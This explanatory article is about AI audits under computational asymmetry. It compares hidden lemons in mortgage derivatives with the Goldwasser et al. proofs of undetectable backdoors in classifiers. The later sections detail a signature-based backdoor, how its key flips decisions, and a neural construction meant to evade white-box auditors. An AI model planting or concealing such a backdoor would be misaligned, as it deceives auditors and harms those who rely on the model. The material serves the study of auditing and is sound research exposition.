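# Auditing AI models when flaws are computationally infeasible to find

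## The difference between lacking information and lacking computing power

In an audit of an AI model, someone other than the developer checks whether the model has the properties the developer promises. Most current models are neural networks, which compute their outputs through long chains of simple arithmetic. Their behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts to fit data. An auditor who has the weights can compute the model's output on any input, but may still be unable to work out everything the developer knows about the model.

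In an informational asymmetry, a seller has facts that the buyer lacks. Economists have studied this problem since 1970, and the obvious remedy is disclosure. In a computational asymmetry, the buyer has all the facts but cannot feasibly compute from them what the seller knows. This matters for audits because the asymmetry may remain even after full disclosure.

### Used cars

The classic account of information asymmetry is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). A car's owner learns over time whether it is good or a lemon (a bad car). A buyer cannot tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2011) gives a numerical example. A working car is worth $1,000 to a buyer, a lemon is worth nothing, and one car in five is a lemon. A car picked at random is worth $800 on average, so no sensible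 buyer pays more. An owner who values a good car at $900 keeps it. As such owners withdraw, lemons make up a larger share of the cars for sale, buyers lower their offers, and eventually only lemons are left.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared, gives the exact condition under which owners of good cars leave the market. Let λ be the share of lemons, and let buyers value a lemon at w_L and a good car at w_H. Owners of good cars leave when they value their cars at more than λw_L + (1 − λ)w_H, which here is $800. An owner who needs cash and would take $750 still sells. The $200 gap between $1,000 and $800 is the lemon cost, the value lost because a buyer must allow for hidden lemons.

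The outcome is worse in Akerlof's own model, where no car sells at any price. Quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price p of up to 2, only owners with x below p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at 0.75p, which is less than the price. Above 2, every owner would sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer.

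Real markets have remedies for the asymmetry between seller and buyer. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing, and Arora and colleagues add repair records. Some of these pass the seller's knowledge to the buyer, and others leave the risk with the seller. An AI audit can remove the asymmetry in the way a mechanic's inspection does, by having the developer hand over the weights, the data and the test results, but only if the auditor can draw the necessary conclusions from them.

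### A contract that only its author can price

Arora and colleagues compare two contracts in *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, a set of slides on the same research. In the first, an ordinary contract, the seller pays $1 million if the Dow Jones stock index is above 11,000 in a year. Its fair price is $1 million times the probability of that event, which either party can estimate. In the second, the seller pays $1 million if the index in a year matches the first five digits of a factor of a 10,000-digit number printed in the contract.

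Suppose the seller made the number by multiplying two primes of 5,000 digits each, and so knows which index levels trigger a payment. If the index now stands near 11,000, the contract has some small value when one of the primes begins with 11482, and it is worthless when both begin with digits far from any level the index could reach. The buyer sees a long number in either case. The buyer has all the information needed to tell these cases apart, since a number completely determines its factors, and with unlimited time could find them by trying every possible divisor.

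Factoring a large number is hard because of the amount of work it takes. In a small example from Arora and colleagues, anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 on paper to get 39,888,977, but recovering the two primes from the product takes hundreds of trial divisions. Multiplying two 5,000-digit numbers by the school method takes about 25 million single-digit multiplications, which a phone can do almost instantly. Recovering them from their product would take roughly 10¹¹⁰ steps, according to the usual running-time formula for the number field sieve, the best published method for ordinary computers.

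The buyer is again in the position of a used-car buyer, guessing at average quality and suspicious of a seller who is keen to sell. Asking for disclosure doesn't help, because the seller has already disclosed every term. The seller could help by publishing the two primes, which the buyer could multiply to check. This works because factors are easy to verify once someone supplies them, but not every hidden property is. Arora and colleagues point out that an honest seller of mortgage derivatives has no known simple way to prove that they contain no cluster of bad assets.

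### What counts as infeasible

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient, or polynomial-time, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. School multiplication qualifies: twice as many digits means about four times the work. An algorithm whose work doubles with each extra digit does not, since going from 100 digits to 200 would multiply the work by 2¹⁰⁰. (Known factoring methods fall in between. They grow faster than any polynomial, though more slowly than that.)

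This definition concerns growth, but a buyer has to deal with one object of a particular size. Keith Irwin raised this problem in a comment on *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post about the finance result on CITP Blog, a Princeton technology-policy blog. He wrote that people often solve real instances of problems that are hard in general, and that nobody had calculated how long real derivatives would take. Boaz Barak, a co-author of the paper, conceded that they had not studied the derivatives actually on the market. He also replied that the paper assumes average-case hardness, which answers a good part of the objection.

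A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs, which may be very rare. It is hard on average if every efficient algorithm almost always fails on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Someone who wants to hide something needs average-case hardness, because they must be able to produce a hard instance whenever they need one and know its answer. For example, a random whole number is often easy to factor, since half of all whole numbers are even. Products of two large random primes are hard to factor, as far as anyone knows, so the seller of the factoring contract would use those.

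A one-way function is the general form of this idea. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026), in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, the opening lecture of an MIT course, define it as a function F that is easy to compute and hard to invert. An efficient algorithm can compute F(x) from x, but when x is a random string of length n, every efficient algorithm given only F(x) has a negligible chance of finding any input that F maps to that value. "Negligible" here means smaller than 1/n, 1/n², and every other inverse power of n, once n is large enough. Multiplying two large primes is one candidate. Another is raising a fixed number to a secret power and keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime.

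They are candidates because nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. The difficulty of factoring is a hardness assumption, meaning an unproved but tested belief that a problem has no efficient algorithm. The testing has intensified. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer used the company's Claude model to help factor a 270-digit number, though Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) attributes the result to coordinated computing capacity, not a new algorithm. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November AI agents lowered the cost of attacking 1,024-bit keys for RSA, an encryption system that relies on the difficulty of factoring. Keys of this old size have about 309 digits, and those of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

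On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but did not name the algorithms. The accompanying guidance still accepts 3,072-bit RSA (about 925 digits) as a stopgap (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*). A British official called the discovery new and valid and also declined to name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). A large enough quantum computer could factor in polynomial time, but nobody has built one. As of December 2026, factoring a 10,000-digit product of two primes is therefore still far beyond every published method. That could change, which matters both to auditors who rely on infeasibility and to those it hinders.

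### When two things look the same

A buyer of an AI model mostly wants to know which of two kinds of object has arrived, a clean model or a tampered one. Cryptographers have a standard way to say that nobody can tell. Take two random sources, P and Q, and a test A that reads one object and answers 1 or 0. The test's advantage is

|Pr[A answers 1 on an object from P] − Pr[A answers 1 on an object from Q]|.

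Two distributions, P and Q, are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has at most a negligible advantage in telling them apart. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition. P and Q are statistically indistinguishable if no test has more than a negligible advantage, however much computing power it uses.

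A pseudorandom generator illustrates the difference between lacking information and lacking computing power. It is an efficient program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random, and cryptographers know how to build one from any one-way function. If the seed has 128 bits and the output has a million, the program can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. A tester with unlimited time can run the program on every seed and check whether a given string is among the outputs. This tester is almost never wrong about whether the string came from the generator or was truly random, while an efficient tester with the same information does hardly better than guessing.

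If a tampered model is only computationally indistinguishable from a clean one, its file contains evidence of the tampering, and an auditor might one day extract it with a better algorithm. If the two are statistically indistinguishable, no future algorithm or machine will allow the auditor to tell them apart reliably using that file alone.

### An audit as a game

Whether an audit "works" has no answer until someone fixes the rules. Cryptographers do this by describing a game between the developer and the auditor, with four things to settle:

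1. Who chooses the model. An honest developer runs the agreed training procedure and delivers what comes out. A dishonest one may deliver anything, and may have designed it with the audit in mind. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan advise preparing for the worst strategy that an adversary with limited computing time could follow.
2. What the auditor sees. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can read the whole model, including its weights. Training data, or a record of the random choices made in training, may come on top.
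3. How long the auditor may compute. The usual limit is polynomial time. A buyer's real limit is often tighter, because an audit that costs as much as training the model again defeats the purpose of buying it.
4. What counts as success. The auditor may have to estimate accuracy, find one bad input, or say whether the model is clean.

In the last version, a fair coin decides whether the auditor receives a clean model or a tampered one, and the auditor guesses which. The auditor's best chance of guessing right is one half plus half the best advantage, so if that advantage is negligible, the audit is barely more accurate than random guessing.

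Small changes to the rules can change who wins. Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under hardness assumptions, that for certain training methods even a white-box auditor loses the guessing game to a developer who plants a backdoor. A backdoor lets whoever holds a secret change the model's output on inputs of their choice. The same auditor might still win a game with another goal, such as mitigation, which means making the model safe to use without establishing whether it has a backdoor.

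### What random testing guarantees

The simplest audit needs only black-box access. The auditor draws inputs at random from the kind the buyer will meet in use, runs the model on them, and compares its outputs with known correct answers. Suppose that 3,000 independent tests turn up no error. If the true error rate were ε, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − ε)³⁰⁰⁰. For ε = 0.1% that comes to just under 5%. The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.1%. (In general, n tests without an error put the rate below roughly 3/n.)

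This is a strong result for so little work. The auditor doesn't need to trust the developer's account of the model or understand its weights, and the result holds for a model of any size. But it holds only if the test inputs resemble the ones the model receives in use, and if the model behaves the same way in testing as in use.

Suppose the developer now makes the model do something harmful on one secret input, chosen at random from 2¹²⁸ possibilities. If the auditor draws 3,000 tests uniformly at random from those possibilities, the chance of hitting the secret input is about 9 in 10³⁶. Running a billion tests a second for the age of the universe would raise that chance to around one in a trillion. The auditor's finding still holds, because a single input in 2¹²⁸ barely changes the average error rate. But the finding only covers inputs that arrive by chance, and anyone who knows the secret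 input can submit it deliberately.

If a program compares each input with a stored secret s, a white-box auditor can read s in the code. But the developer can instead store F(s), where F is a one-way function, and have the program compare F(input) with that value. Login systems protect passwords similarly. The auditor can then see that the program checks for a particular input but cannot feasibly work out which one. Hiding the check as well is much harder, because the developer has to build a tampered model that is computationally indistinguishable from a clean one.

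### What a buyer wants to know

Under the conditions above, random testing shows whether a model is accurate on average, but not whether any single answer is correct. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan describe a patient who hears that a model is 99% accurate and wants to know whether its diagnosis from one particular medical file is correct.

Someone who planted a flaw in the model may have chosen one that the audit would miss, so the buyer may be unable to rule out planted flaws even with the 3,000 clean tests and the complete weights.

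The finished weights may not show whether a model was trained as agreed. A buyer can ask for verifiable training, meaning evidence, checkable by an outsider, that the model came from a stated training procedure. Even perfect evidence of this kind would not show that the model is accurate, robust or fair, because, as Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan note, following a procedure faithfully does not give the result those properties.

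Buyers also need to know whether the audited model is the one now running. Many buyers can only query a model on the developer's servers, so the developer could show the auditor one model and serve customers another. Attestation, a signed statement by hardware about which program and data it is running, addresses this problem if the buyer trusts the hardware and its maker.

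## Proofs from finance: bad assets hidden in derivatives

No bank would sell the factoring contract, because its only purpose is to be hard to price. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* shows that the same difficulty can arise in mortgage securities, which banks sold in large numbers before the 2008 financial crisis. Arora and colleagues circulated the argument in 2009, presented it at a conference in 2010 and published a shorter account in 2011.

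### How pooling is supposed to help

Securitization turns loans into securities that investors can buy. A bank pools many mortgages and sells claims on the borrowers' payments. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) ranks these claims in levels called tranches. Investors in the senior tranche are paid first, and those in the junior tranche get what remains, so they take the first losses.

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2011) uses a pool of 100 mortgages as an example. Each pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults, and the senior tranche takes the first $80 million. Suppose the bank knows whether the default rate is 10% or 15%, and the buyer doesn't. The whole pool is worth $90 million at the lower rate and $85 million at the higher one. But the senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default. If they default independently,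 its expected value differs by only about $150,000 between the two rates.

A buyer of the senior tranche therefore has little reason to worry about the bank's private information. The bank can also show confidence in its mortgages by keeping the junior tranche. In a 2005 model by the economist Peter DeMarzo, the lemon cost of a single well-designed CDO approaches zero as the pool grows. Together, these points form the standard argument that CDOs reduce the lemons problem.

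### A portfolio as a graph

DeMarzo's proof covers a single CDO that contains all of the seller's assets. A large bank sells thousands of CDOs and decides which assets go into each. Arora and colleagues study what the bank can do with that freedom.

The model has N asset classes, such as loans made in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. The bank sells M CDOs, each containing D assets from D different classes. These holdings form a bipartite graph, which can be drawn as a row of dots for the classes and a row for the CDOs, with a line joining each CDO to the classes its assets come from.

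Buyers see the whole graph. They know that an asset from a good class pays out with probability one half, and that an asset from a lemon class always defaults. They also know that the number of lemon classes is n on average and at most 2n. Only the seller knows which classes are lemons.

If the bank assigns assets to CDOs at random, every CDO gets a few lemons. A dishonest bank can instead pack the lemons into a small number of CDOs, which Arora and colleagues call a booby trap.

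### Why packing pays

The effect is clearest for a "binary" CDO, which pays a fixed sum if the number of defaults stays within a threshold and nothing otherwise. In a pool of 10,000 good assets, 5,000 default on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If the threshold is 5,150 defaults, three standard deviations above the average, the CDO pays nothing in about one in 740 cases.

If 300 of the good assets are replaced with lemons, the expected number of defaults rises to 300 + 9,700/2 = 5,150, and the CDO fails half the time. With 600 lemons, it fails 99.9% of the time. In general, t lemons raise the expected number of defaults from D/2 to (D + t)/2, while the standard deviation is about √D/2. A few times √D lemons, a small share of a large pool, are therefore enough to greatly raise the chance of failure. Arora and colleagues compare this to an election in which n people vote at random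 and a bloc of about √n voters has a good chance of deciding the result.

Suppose a bank sells 1,000 of these CDOs, built from a million classes of ten assets each, and one class in 1,000 is a lemon, which makes 10,000 lemon assets. An honest bank spreads them out, about ten to a CDO, while a dishonest bank puts 400 into each of 25 CDOs, which then each fail 85% of the time. The bank pays buyers out of the assets' earnings, so when a binary CDO fails, the bank keeps whatever that CDO's assets earned.

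If an asset that pays yields one unit, the lemons reduce what buyers can expect by roughly these amounts:

| What buyers hold | Lemons spread out | Lemons packed into 25 CDOs |
|---|---|---|
| The assets themselves | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Binary CDOs | 2,500 | 102,000 |
| Senior tranches of ordinary CDOs | 8 | 1,350 |

Buyers of binary CDOs lose half as much with honest pooling as they would on the bare assets, but twenty times as much with packing, because one default beyond the threshold cancels a payment of 4,850 units. An ordinary, or tranched, CDO only deducts the defaults beyond the threshold from the payment, so a lemon can never cost buyers more than the asset would have paid. Packing still makes their loss more than a hundred times what it would be with honest pooling.

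Real CDOs are tranched, but Arora and colleagues argue that the binary results still matter for them. Even a small loss can cause a rating downgrade, a collapse in price or a lawsuit, so the holder's cost jumps at the threshold.

### The search a buyer faces

A buyer could catch the dishonest bank in this small market by checking how many classes each pair of CDOs shares. Two honestly built CDOs share about 100 classes, give or take 10, while two from the trap share about 250. A laptop can compare all half a million pairs. To avoid detection, the bank needs a larger market and a less conspicuous trap.

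The buyer's task is then a version of the planted dense subgraph problem, which is to tell two kinds of graph apart:

- In an honest graph, each CDO draws its D classes at random.
- In a tampered graph, the seller picks a secret set of 2n classes and a secret set of m CDOs. Each of those m CDOs draws d of its classes from the secret set and the rest at random. The other CDOs draw slightly less from the secret set, so that every class appears about as often as before.

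Arora and colleagues check several known methods, including counting shared classes, counting short loops in the graph, and semidefinite programming, a general optimization technique. All of these methods fail when d is a few times √D and m is at most about n√(M/N), ignoring logarithmic factors. The hardness assumption is that every other polynomial-time algorithm fails too.

A buyer with unlimited computing power could detect the tampering by checking every set of 2n classes to see whether it is over-represented in some group of m CDOs. Arora and colleagues prove that a random graph almost never contains such a cluster, so finding one is close to proof of tampering. But with 1,000 classes, 20 of them lemons, there are already about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets to check. If the assumption holds, the honest and tampered portfolios are computationally but not statistically indistinguishable.

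### Comparing lemon costs

For these portfolios, Arora and colleagues define the lemon cost as

E[payout with no lemons] − min E[payout with 2n lemon classes],

where the minimum is over all the ways the seller could place the lemons. A seller who has no lemons will trade only if cash is worth at least this much more to them than the assets. For the bare assets, the lemon cost is N/2 − (N − 2n)/2 = n.

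An unbounded buyer can refuse any portfolio that contains a trap, so it faces only the lemon cost of honest pooling. A bounded buyer has to allow for the largest trap it could miss. The table below gives both costs for CDOs and for CDO²s, which are CDOs whose assets are tranches of other CDOs. The last column uses the parameters Arora and colleagues chose for their CDO² results (M = N^0.8, D = N^0.3, n = N^0.8 and m = N^0.7), with N set at ten billion. That gives 100 million CDOs of 1,000 assets each, and a trap of ten million CDOs.

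| Security | Unbounded buyer | Bounded buyer | Both costs at N = 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No derivatives | n | n | n and n |
| Binary CDO | nN/(M√D) | n√(N/M) | 3.2n and 10n |
| Tranched CDO | nN/(MD) | n√(N/(MD)) | 0.1n and 0.32n |
| Binary CDO² | about 0 | N/4 | about 0 and 25n |
| Tranched CDO² | about 0 | n√(N/(MD)) | about 0 and 0.32n |

The figure for the binary CDO² is its entire payout. A buyer with unlimited computing power can limit their loss to almost nothing, while a buyer with limited computing power may lose everything.

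Binary CDOs do badly at these sizes even for a buyer with unlimited computing power, because they reduce the lemon cost only if M√D is much larger than N. With a million assets in each pool and rarer lemons, derivatives would cut the lemon cost tenfold, to 0.1n, for a buyer who could check them, but raise it tenfold, to 10n, for one who could not. Tranched CDOs never have a higher lemon cost than the bare assets, but they reduce it less for a buyer with limited computing power.

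These formulas leave out constant and logarithmic factors, which could easily cancel a factor of ten. Arora and colleagues write that most of the effects already appear at sizes in the thousands, but they give no calculation. The formulas are more useful for ranking securities. *Complexity in Financial Markets* (Brunnermeier and Oehmke, 2009) had noted that a complex security is hard to define. Many people regard CDOs as complex and bank shares as simpler, though the payoffs of bank shares are even more complicated. The lemon cost is one measure of complexity, and it ranks a binary CDO² as far more complex than a binary CDO.

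The cost doesn't fall only on buyers who are fooled. In a second model, adapted from DeMarzo's, buyers know that they cannot check for traps and lower their offers accordingly. The seller values an asset worth $1 at 90 cents, because cash is more useful to them, and on average one class in ten is a lemon. To signal quality, the seller holds back part of what they could sell and so loses some of the gain from trade. As a share of the value of a portfolio with no lemons, a seller with an average number of lemons loses:

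- 6.23% by selling the assets directly;
- 1% by selling one large CDO;
- 2.34% by selling many CDOs to unbounded buyers;
- 8.54% by selling many CDOs to bounded buyers.

Selling nothing would lose 9%. For the last two cases in the list, Arora and colleagues assume a range of values for the CDOs and place the seller at the top of it. At the middle of the range, the losses would be about 1.9% and 7.5%, which leaves the order unchanged. A seller who has planted no bad assets therefore does worse with many CDOs than with none, because buyers can't tell this seller from a dishonest one.

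### Proving the tampering afterwards

In the simplest version of the model, the buyer can detect the trap once the loans have paid or defaulted. Every asset in a lemon class defaults, which almost never happens in a large good class, so the buyer learns which classes were lemons and can see where the seller put them.

Arora and colleagues then let the default rates of good and lemon classes overlap. Good classes range from 20% to 80%, and lemon classes from 50% to 80%. The averages still differ, at 50% and 65%, so packing remains profitable. But half of the good classes now look like lemons even after all the results are in, and under a related hardness assumption, the buyer still cannot detect the packing.

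This theorem is weaker than the one about the time of sale. It uses a differently generated graph, in which a buyer may be able to tell that someone planted a cluster, though not where. In their slides, Arora and colleagues conclude that a buyer seems to have no way to prove the cheating in court. That goes further than the theorem, since a court might accept statistical evidence that a cluster exists.

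A contract could impose a large fine if anyone later finds a dense cluster. But a seller often has to build the CDOs under other constraints, and may create a cluster without knowing it. A buyer who found it by luck or with a great deal of computing could collect the fine. If the contract offered a refund instead, whoever knew about the cluster could wait to see how the assets perform and then decide whether to cancel the sale.

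### Objections to the model

Critics first questioned the hardness assumption on which the result depends. Barak replied that it concerns average cases, but that doesn't show that it is true. *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge*, a blog post about the result, says a better algorithm for finding dense subgraphs is much more likely than a solution to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary published with the 2011 account, also warns that the assumption is less standard than P ≠ NP and could be false.

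In the comments on CITP Blog, Keith Irwin also asked whether a buyer could rely on an approximate price. The assumption rules out any efficient estimate that is reliably lower for tampered portfolios than for honest ones, because such an estimate would distinguish the two. A buyer can still compute a price that is right for honest portfolios, but it will be too high for tampered ones.

The model's assumptions about banks are easier to dispute. Real issuers try to build a diversified pool rather than assign assets at random, but Arora and colleagues treat the result as if it were random. A bank may also have less freedom than the model assumes, or may not know exactly which of its assets are bad. On the other hand, real buyers searched far less thoroughly than the model allows. Rating agencies relied on simple simulations, which could miss even tampering that known algorithms would find. The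 theorem can't settle whether mortgage securities with hidden bad assets actually did worse.

A bank with a reputation to protect might also choose not to cheat. Arora and colleagues accept that reputation can solve any lemons problem, but their model leaves it out. They quote Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, who admitted in 2008 that he had been wrong to assume that banks' self-interest would lead them to protect their shareholders.

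### Taking the choice away from the seller

If the danger comes from the seller's freedom to choose where assets go, buyers could ask for the assets to be assigned at random. One commenter on CITP Blog proposed that buyer and seller assign them together, using a random number generator that both can inspect. Arora and colleagues mention using random bits from a trusted public authority, but note that this is harder to apply when the seller has other constraints to satisfy.

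Zuckerman (2019) explains in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* that the source of the randomness matters too. If the rule is to scramble the current time with a cryptographic function, a seller can try many times of day, or many ways of naming the assets, and keep the most profitable result. A seller can't choose the digits of π, but nobody has proved that they would spread the lemons well.

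Zuckerman proposes prescribing the graph. Checking that an arbitrary graph has no dense cluster is hard, but mathematicians can construct particular graphs that provably have none. A regulator could require one of these graphs, or a seller could adopt one to attract buyers, who can easily check that the seller has used it. The seller still assigns assets to positions in the graph, but gains little from choosing the assignment.

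The graph is an expander, meaning that any small set of assets reaches almost as many derivatives as it could. Suppose each asset belongs to d derivatives. Any small set of ℓ assets then has dℓ lines, which reach at least (d − Δ)ℓ different derivatives, where Δ is small compared with d. At most Δℓ lines therefore lead to a derivative that another line has already reached, so at least (d − 2Δ)ℓ derivatives contain exactly one asset from the set.

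If those ℓ assets are the lemons, most derivatives that contain a lemon contain exactly one, wherever the seller puts the lemons. Zuckerman proves that moving the lemons can change the total value of any tranche by at most 2Δ/d of the value the lemons destroy overall. With d = 100 and Δ = 5, that is 10%. Buyers still bear the cost of the lemons under honest placement, but most of the extra cost of dishonest placement disappears. The proof requires no hardness assumption, and it allows for events such as a recession that affect all the assets at once.

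Zuckerman's result covers tranched CDOs but not binary ones, and only small numbers of lemons. The known constructions are far from practical. With ten billion assets, a billion derivatives and 1,000 derivatives per asset, one setting of his formula limits the seller's gain to about 39% of the value destroyed, but only if there are at most two lemons. Random graphs are usually much better expanders, but nobody knows an efficient way to certify that a particular graph is a good expander.

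The 2009 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* also proposes changing the payment rule to a tree of majorities. This rule groups the assets in threes, takes the majority result in each group, and repeats the process on those results until one remains. With 59,049 assets (3¹⁰), a seller would need to control on the order of 1,000 of them to shift the outcome substantially. With an ordinary threshold, a few times 243 (the square root of 59,049) would be enough. Planting as many lemons as the tree requires becomes detectable once the results are known. Arora and colleagues prove this only in their simple model, and they leave open whether anyone would have an economic use for such a security.

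### Hard prices without a dishonest seller

In the CDO model, the seller knows which classes are lemons and the buyer doesn't. In the model from Braverman and Pasricha's *The computational hardness of pricing compound options*, everyone has the same complete information and nobody cheats, but prices can still be infeasible to compute.

A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price on a fixed date. A compound option is an option on another option. Suppose a security will pay $1 or nothing, depending on the results of 100 coin flips and a published formula. A package contains two call options, each giving the right to buy the security for 50 cents just before the last flip. If the security will pay $1 whichever way that flip lands, it is worth $1 and each option is worth 50 cents, so the package is worth $1. If only one result leads to a payment, the security is worth 50 cents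 and the options are worth nothing.

A second package, with options on the first, does the same for the preceding flip. After 100 layers, the final package is worth $1 if all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of flips lead to a payment, and nothing otherwise. To price it, a buyer has to find out whether any sequence fails to pay, even though each one has almost no chance of happening.

Braverman and Pasricha prove that pricing is harder still with options to sell. With unlimited layers, it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using a polynomial amount of memory. Even three layers take on the order of 10¹⁸ simulations if the buyer can learn about the security only by simulating its possible outcomes and needs each layer's value to within a thousandth. A firm with more computers would then have an advantage over an equally informed firm with fewer.

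These results concern the worst case. They don't show how a seller could produce hard-to-price options on demand while knowing their prices, which a seller of tampered CDOs can do.

### From portfolios to model weights

A developer who hands over every weight is in much the same position as a bank that publishes its whole graph. Even with a computer no faster than the buyer's, either may be able to plant a structure that the buyer can't feasibly find. If buyers can't rule out a planted flaw, they may discount honest developers' models too.

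Zuckerman's remedy applies only partly to AI models. A buyer can specify an entire portfolio graph in advance, but not the weights of a useful model, because nobody knows those weights before training. The buyer could instead specify the training procedure and ask for verifiable training. The developer may still have choices within that procedure, such as the random starting values, just as a seller can pick a convenient time of day to generate random numbers.

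Lemons hidden in CDOs differ from backdoors hidden in AI models. A CDO buyer lacks a fact about the world, namely which asset classes are lemons, whereas a model's weights determine its output on every input. Packing lemons together also lowers the average payout, so a buyer who holds enough CDOs will eventually notice the losses, while a backdoor can leave a model's average accuracy unchanged. Lemons default on their own, but the holder of a backdoor key decides when to use it.

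The finance proof also depends on an exact description of honest behaviour, in which the seller chooses each CDO's classes at random. A similar proof for neural networks has to specify what honest training produces, then show that no efficient test can distinguish a tampered model from an honestly trained one.

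## Proofs that a trained classifier can carry an undetectable backdoor

In a 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires a company, Snoogle, to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or reject loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has planted a backdoor, and it sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which small details to change so that the bank approves the loan.

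Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under hardness assumptions, some backdoors have no efficient detector. Earlier researchers had tested hidden backdoors only against existing detectors, so a better detector might still have found them.

### The definition

An honest company runs an efficient training procedure, Train. It takes labelled examples, such as past applications marked as repaid or defaulted, and returns a classifier h. For an application x, h(x) is +1 for approval and −1 for rejection. A backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms:

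- Backdoor takes the same examples and returns a classifier h′ together with a backdoor key.
- Activate takes an application x and the key, and returns an altered application x′ within a fixed distance γ of x, such that h′(x′) = −h′(x).

The distance can be the number of entries that differ or the ordinary geometric distance. Train and Backdoor both use random numbers, so each can produce many classifiers. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every distribution of examples, the classifiers Backdoor produces are computationally indistinguishable from those Train produces.

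A backdoor is black-box undetectable if auditors who can only query a classifier cannot tell whether it has the backdoor or was trained honestly. It is white-box undetectable if they cannot tell even when they can inspect the classifier's weights. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* links each case to a reason a bank might outsource training. A bank without machine-learning staff lets the contractor, Snoogle, choose the training method and tests only the result. A bank that has the expertise but lacks the computers specifies the method and inspects the weights.

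Either kind of undetectability guarantees that the tampered classifier h′ is not noticeably less accurate than h. Otherwise, an auditor could tell them apart by measuring their accuracy, which is an efficient test. Altered applications must therefore be extremely rare among ordinary ones.

Many neural networks with no planted flaw still misclassify some inputs after a tiny change. These altered inputs are called natural adversarial examples. Anyone can search for them, whereas Activate works only with the key. A backdoor can exist even when Train never produces a classifier with natural adversarial examples.

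### A hidden check that fits any classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple backdoor. Suppose the bank encodes an application as a long list of positive and negative numbers. Snoogle divides the list into 128 groups and picks a secret bit for each. The altered classifier checks whether the number of non-negative entries in each group is odd or even. If all 128 results match the secret bits, the classifier outputs the sign of another entry that Snoogle chose. Otherwise it outputs the original decision.

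An ordinary application passes this check with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. Someone who knows the secret bits can make any application pass by changing the sign of at most one entry in each group, and can choose the decision by changing one more sign. But the secret bits are part of the network, so anyone who reads the weights can find them and use the backdoor too.

Digital signatures solve this problem for Snoogle. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the public verification key can check the signature. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures for many other messages of their choice.

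Snoogle treats each application as three parts: a block of bits σ that can hold a signature, a single bit y that gives the desired decision, and everything else, w. The altered classifier is

h′(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The backdoor key is the signing key. To get a loan approved, Snoogle sets y to 0, signs (w, 0) and writes the signature in place of σ. If signatures are n bits long, at most n + 1 bits change.

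In the bank example, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest changing the least significant bits of the requested amount. Those bits can't hold a signature, which is 512 bits long in Ed25519, a widely used scheme. A scanned payslip with a million pixels could easily hold one, since each pixel's brightness has one least significant bit. About half of the 512 bits would already be right by chance, so Snoogle would change around 256 pixels by one brightness level each.

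The original and altered classifiers can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Finding such an input without the signing key would require forging a signature, so no efficient tester can find even one. Reading all the weights doesn't help a tester find one, because they contain the verification key but not the signing key. A tester with black-box access could detect the backdoor only by finding such an input, so the backdoor is black-box undetectable. The proof works for any classifier, however Snoogle trained it.

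The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. Cryptographers had shown by 1990 how to build a secure signature scheme from any one-way function. Nearly all other cryptography also depends on one-way functions, so, as Quanta Magazine explains, the backdoor is undetectable as long as any kind of cryptography is possible. If someone found a fast way to factor large numbers, Snoogle could use a signature scheme based on a different problem.

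### What a reader of the weights might find

The signature backdoor is not designed to withstand white-box access. In its simplest form, the signature check is a separate piece of code attached to the classifier. Honest training would not produce such code, and an auditor who found it could delete it.

Snoogle could instead build the check out of artificial neurons. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a four-layer network that does this for one signature scheme. The first layer multiplies every bit of the message by every bit of the signature, and the second takes sines of weighted sums of these products. The third tests whether each sine is close to zero, and the fourth tests whether all of them passed. Adding this network to a classifier that already has at least four layers would not make the classifier deeper. The result looks more like the product of ordinary training, but Goldwasser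 and colleagues have not proved that an auditor could not recognise it.

An auditor who recognises the check still can't use the backdoor without the signing key. But the bank would then have the verification key, and could identify each of Snoogle's customers by testing every application it has ever received for a valid signature.

### Why customers cannot resell the service

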